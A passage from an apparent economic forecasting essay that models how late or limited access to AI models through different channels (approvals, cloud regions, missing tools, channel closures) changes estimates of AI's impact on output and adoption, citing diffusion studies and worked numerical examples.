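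Merali's experiment gives some idea of how much missing tools can reduce the gains from AI. Participants had a text chatbot with limited access to other software, so they were in much the same position as an organisation whose channel offers only chat. On analytical tasks, AI raised their earnings, including bonuses for quality, by $1.58 per minute. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet program and emailing it, the gain was $0.34, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, so missing tools may not explain the whole difference.

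Older technologies show a similar contrast between late arrival and shallow use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. It measured a country's lag (the age of the best version it used) separately from how intensively the country used the technology. Poor countries' lags moved closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in intensity widened. In the paper's model, lags account for a significant part of the income divergence in the 19th century, and intensity accounts for the divergence in the 20th.

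The average lag in that study was 42 years, so the study is a loose guide to a bank that waits four months. Countries also use technologies less for reasons other than missing functions, such as taxes or a lack of roads. The gap in intensity may not be permanent. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the data to 31 technologies and found that developing economies still used them only 53% as intensively as advanced ones on average, but that the gap had started to narrow for technologies introduced since 2000. Digital functions are easier to add than roads, so K for a slow channel should probably rise over time.

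### Groups that others depend on

The model adds up the groups as if none of them depended on the others. A drug company with the newest AI can design compounds faster, but it still needs hospitals to run trials and a regulator to approve the result. If the hospitals and regulator are in the slow group, their delay also holds back the drug company.

Simple shares are good enough when Hulten's theorem applies. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains that, under this theorem, a small change in one industry's efficiency in a perfectly competitive economy affects total output in proportion to the industry's sales. This rule can fail badly when the change is large and buyers have no good substitute. After a series of supply shocks, oil sales rose from about 2% of world output in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so an equal shock did four times as much damage in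 1980. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) finds that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks.

A formula with limited substitution shows what this could mean for a slow channel. Let x be the productivity of the fast and middle groups together, y that of the slow group, and 1 the level of both before AI. Then

output = 1 / (0.9/x + 0.1/y).

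If x doubles while y stays at 1, output rises to 1.82. If y then doubles too, output reaches 2, so the slow group's catch-up adds 18% of the original output, although its share is only 10%.

| Productivity of the other groups | Gain when the slow group catches up | Gain that its 10% share would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.4% | 2% |
| 2 | 18% | 10% |
| 5 | 143% | 40% |

For a forecast in which AI adds a few per cent to output, the correction is tiny. It becomes large only if other groups get far ahead. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a related argument about tasks, that growth can't accelerate until nearly all the "weak links" have been automated, which delays the large gains. Such gaps opened slowly in the past. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that the task-level productivity of machines grew at least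 three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At three points a year, the ratio of machine to labour productivity doubles in about 23 years.

The formula understates the constraint imposed by a regulator whose approval the law requires, because a company can't make up for a missing licence with more of something else. A forecaster could handle such cases separately, for example by limiting the drug industry's impact to the number of drugs the regulator can approve.

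Dependence can also work the other way. If one bank gets its AI agents late, borrowers can move to a faster bank, so the economy loses less than the slow bank does. The slow group's w should then be lower than its share of output, and the fast group's w should be higher than its share.

### Late groups that catch up by copying

A late group can learn from early users which tasks suit AI, how to train staff and what tends to go wrong. Fink and colleagues describe "epidemic" models of diffusion, in which such learning reduces the uncertainty for those who have not yet adopted. A simple version is

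monthly adoption rate = p + q × share of the fast group that has already adopted,

where p is the rate without copying and q the strength of copying. Let p be 1/36, as before, and q 0.03. When the slow group gets access at month 24, 49% of the fast group has adopted. The slow group then adopts at 4.1% of its remaining users a month instead of 2.7%.

The Pentagon looks like a late group catching up quickly. According to Harper, only about 80,000 of the department's people used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, mostly through systems built in-house. Nine and a half months after the department's GenAI.mil site opened, 57% of the workforce had tried it. On a curve of the same form as F, that pace corresponds to a time constant of about 11 months, much faster than the example's 36. But the half million near-daily users are only 17% of the workforce, which corresponds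 to about 52 months, slower than the example. Some managers also told their staff to use the site, so copying is not the only explanation.

If the slow group's time constant were 18 months, the shortfall from late access at month 60 would fall from 3.5% to 0.7%. But the slow group would also overtake the fast one at month 48. Copying alone can't explain this, because a group that copies others has less to learn from them as it catches up. A forecaster who expects overtaking needs another reason for it, such as a central order to use AI or the absence of old software.

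A shortage of computing capacity can also limit catching up. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference that the department didn't have enough capacity and would have to match models to tasks more carefully. The access date has passed for these users, but the shortage could still limit K or push some of them to smaller models with a lower v.

### Faster progress in models

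A version lag of a few months costs little if models improve slowly. If their value grows by a fraction g each year, a lag of L months reduces the value available to a group by

1 − (1 + g)^(−L/12).

| Yearly growth in value | Loss with a 4-month lag | Loss with a 7.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 13% | 22% |
| 100% | 21% | 35% |

So a channel can stay as slow as it was and still fall further behind in value. The lag may also change. If developers release models more often but an isolated site still installs one every six months, the gap in average model age widens because the fastest channel's models are newer on average.

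Growth figures like Merali's average over many tasks, so they also can't be used to predict when a new model will cause a sudden jump in value for one of them. If a new model is the first that can reliably handle insurance claims, an insurer without it loses the whole value of that use, rather than 5% or 8%, until it gets access. The simultaneous acceleration among ChatGPT Enterprise customers in early 2026 may reflect such a jump. In the forecasting model, F depends on the time since a group got access and v depends on the calendar date, so this acceleration belongs mainly in v. A forecaster who put it into F would wrongly expect every future customer to speed up at the same point after adoption.

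### Channels that close

In the formula, each group gets access once and keeps it. The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models showed that groups can lose access. A commercial dispute could also close a channel, though both sides would usually have strong reasons to avoid it. For example, Rijo reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all resell its models.

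Adding the risk of an interruption to the average delay produces a forecast that matches no possible future. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the newest models become unavailable for six months around month 36. The average delay is 0.6 months, and delaying every group by that much lowers impact at month 36 by about 1%. But there is a 90% chance of no interruption and a 10% chance that everyone falls back on older models. If those provide 80% of the value, impact drops by 20% for half a year.

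If the middle group permanently lost its only channel at month 36, with no substitute, total impact would fall by 18% and wouldn't recover. This could happen if a government barred exports of frontier models to the countries in that group.

It is therefore better to run the model several times, for example with no closure, a three-week closure like the one in June, a six-month closure, and the permanent loss of a region. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using forecasts of advanced AI to structure scenarios rather than as single figures to optimise around. They also suggest conditional questions, because a probability alone doesn't show a decision-maker whether any action would change it. A finance ministry could ask how much less it would lose in the six-month scenario if public bodies kept a tested open-weight model ready. It can answer that question without knowing the chance of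 such a closure, which nobody can estimate well from one event.

### Counting the same delay twice

Economy-wide adoption data already include channel delays. When the Census Bureau counts the firms that use AI, it counts those still waiting for a security review as non-users. A forecaster who fits F to such data and then subtracts delays for the slow groups counts those delays twice.

In the worked example, adoption is 21.4% at month 12 and 57.6% at month 36, with all delays included. If a forecaster uses this national curve for F and applies the delays of nine and 24 months again, the forecast falls to 16.1% at month 12 and 51.6% at month 36. The first figure is about a quarter too low and the second about a tenth.

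One way to avoid this is to use a separate start date for each organisation. Chatterji and colleagues count weeks from each customer's adoption date, so their curves exclude the wait before adoption. But their data describe how use grows after adoption, and leave out organisations that had access and never signed up. Another way is to fit F only to firms that had an open channel from the start, though these may be unusually keen on AI.

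The simplest approach is often to keep the national curve as it is and use the model only to estimate the effect of a change in access. If the model gives 57.6% adoption in a given month with today's delays and 63.2% without them, the forecaster can multiply the national forecast for that month by 63.2 / 57.6 = 1.10 to estimate adoption without the delays. Errors in F partly cancel because they affect both runs.

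A forecast can also count a missing function twice. A function that will arrive late should change only the access date for the work that needs it, and one that will never arrive should change only K. Forecasters shouldn't estimate K from a survey of today's users without a correction, because many of them are still at an early stage of F. In the Census data of Bonney and colleagues, 65% of the firms whose workers used AI limited it to three or fewer kinds of task. That figure measures depth of use in the winter of 2025–26 and shouldn't be treated as a permanent ceiling, because those firms may later use AI for more kinds of task.

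The weight w is a share of output, so the employment-weighted Census figure suits it better than the unweighted share of firms that use AI.

### What to track

**Approval times** determine much of the access date, a. Useful records give the date an organisation first asked for a model, the date it allowed the first real use, and whether it had approved an earlier model from the same channel. They must include reviews that are still open. If six of ten reviews took an average of 60 days and the other four are still open after 200, the average for all ten will be at least 116 days.

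**Release dates by channel** determine the rest of a and much of L. A forecaster should record when each model became generally available in each channel and region, list preview dates in a separate column, and note which models never became available. Broad categories such as "government" are too coarse, because some models reach a government cloud on release day and others two months later.

**Missing functions** are the best guide to K, but counting them is nearly useless because one missing connection can matter more than ten missing conveniences. A better method is to list an organisation's main tasks and check which ones staff can complete from start to finish through the channel. Harper notes that Pentagon staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026. A simple checklist would therefore mark "agents" as available, even though an official complained in September that the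 chatbot didn't work inside the office inbox.

**Revenue by channel** combines adoption, depth and price, so it is a check on the whole model rather than a source for any one term. Trouble in a channel might appear in its revenue within a quarter, since, according to 龙, Anthropic's confidential prospectus warned that most of its large customers had no long-term contracts and could cut their spending at any time. But a rise in one channel may only mean that customers have moved there from another. Figures for tokens and active customers in each channel would help to show whether they have, and developers could publish these without naming anyone.

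A forecaster should decide in advance which changes in these records would lead to a new forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend such triggers and warn that yearly assessments could be too slow if AI advances quickly. For the worked example, one trigger could be a second model in a row that reaches isolated sites within three months. That would be a reason to shorten the slow group's version lag, but not to bring forward its 24-month access date, which depends mostly on approvals and on opening the channel.
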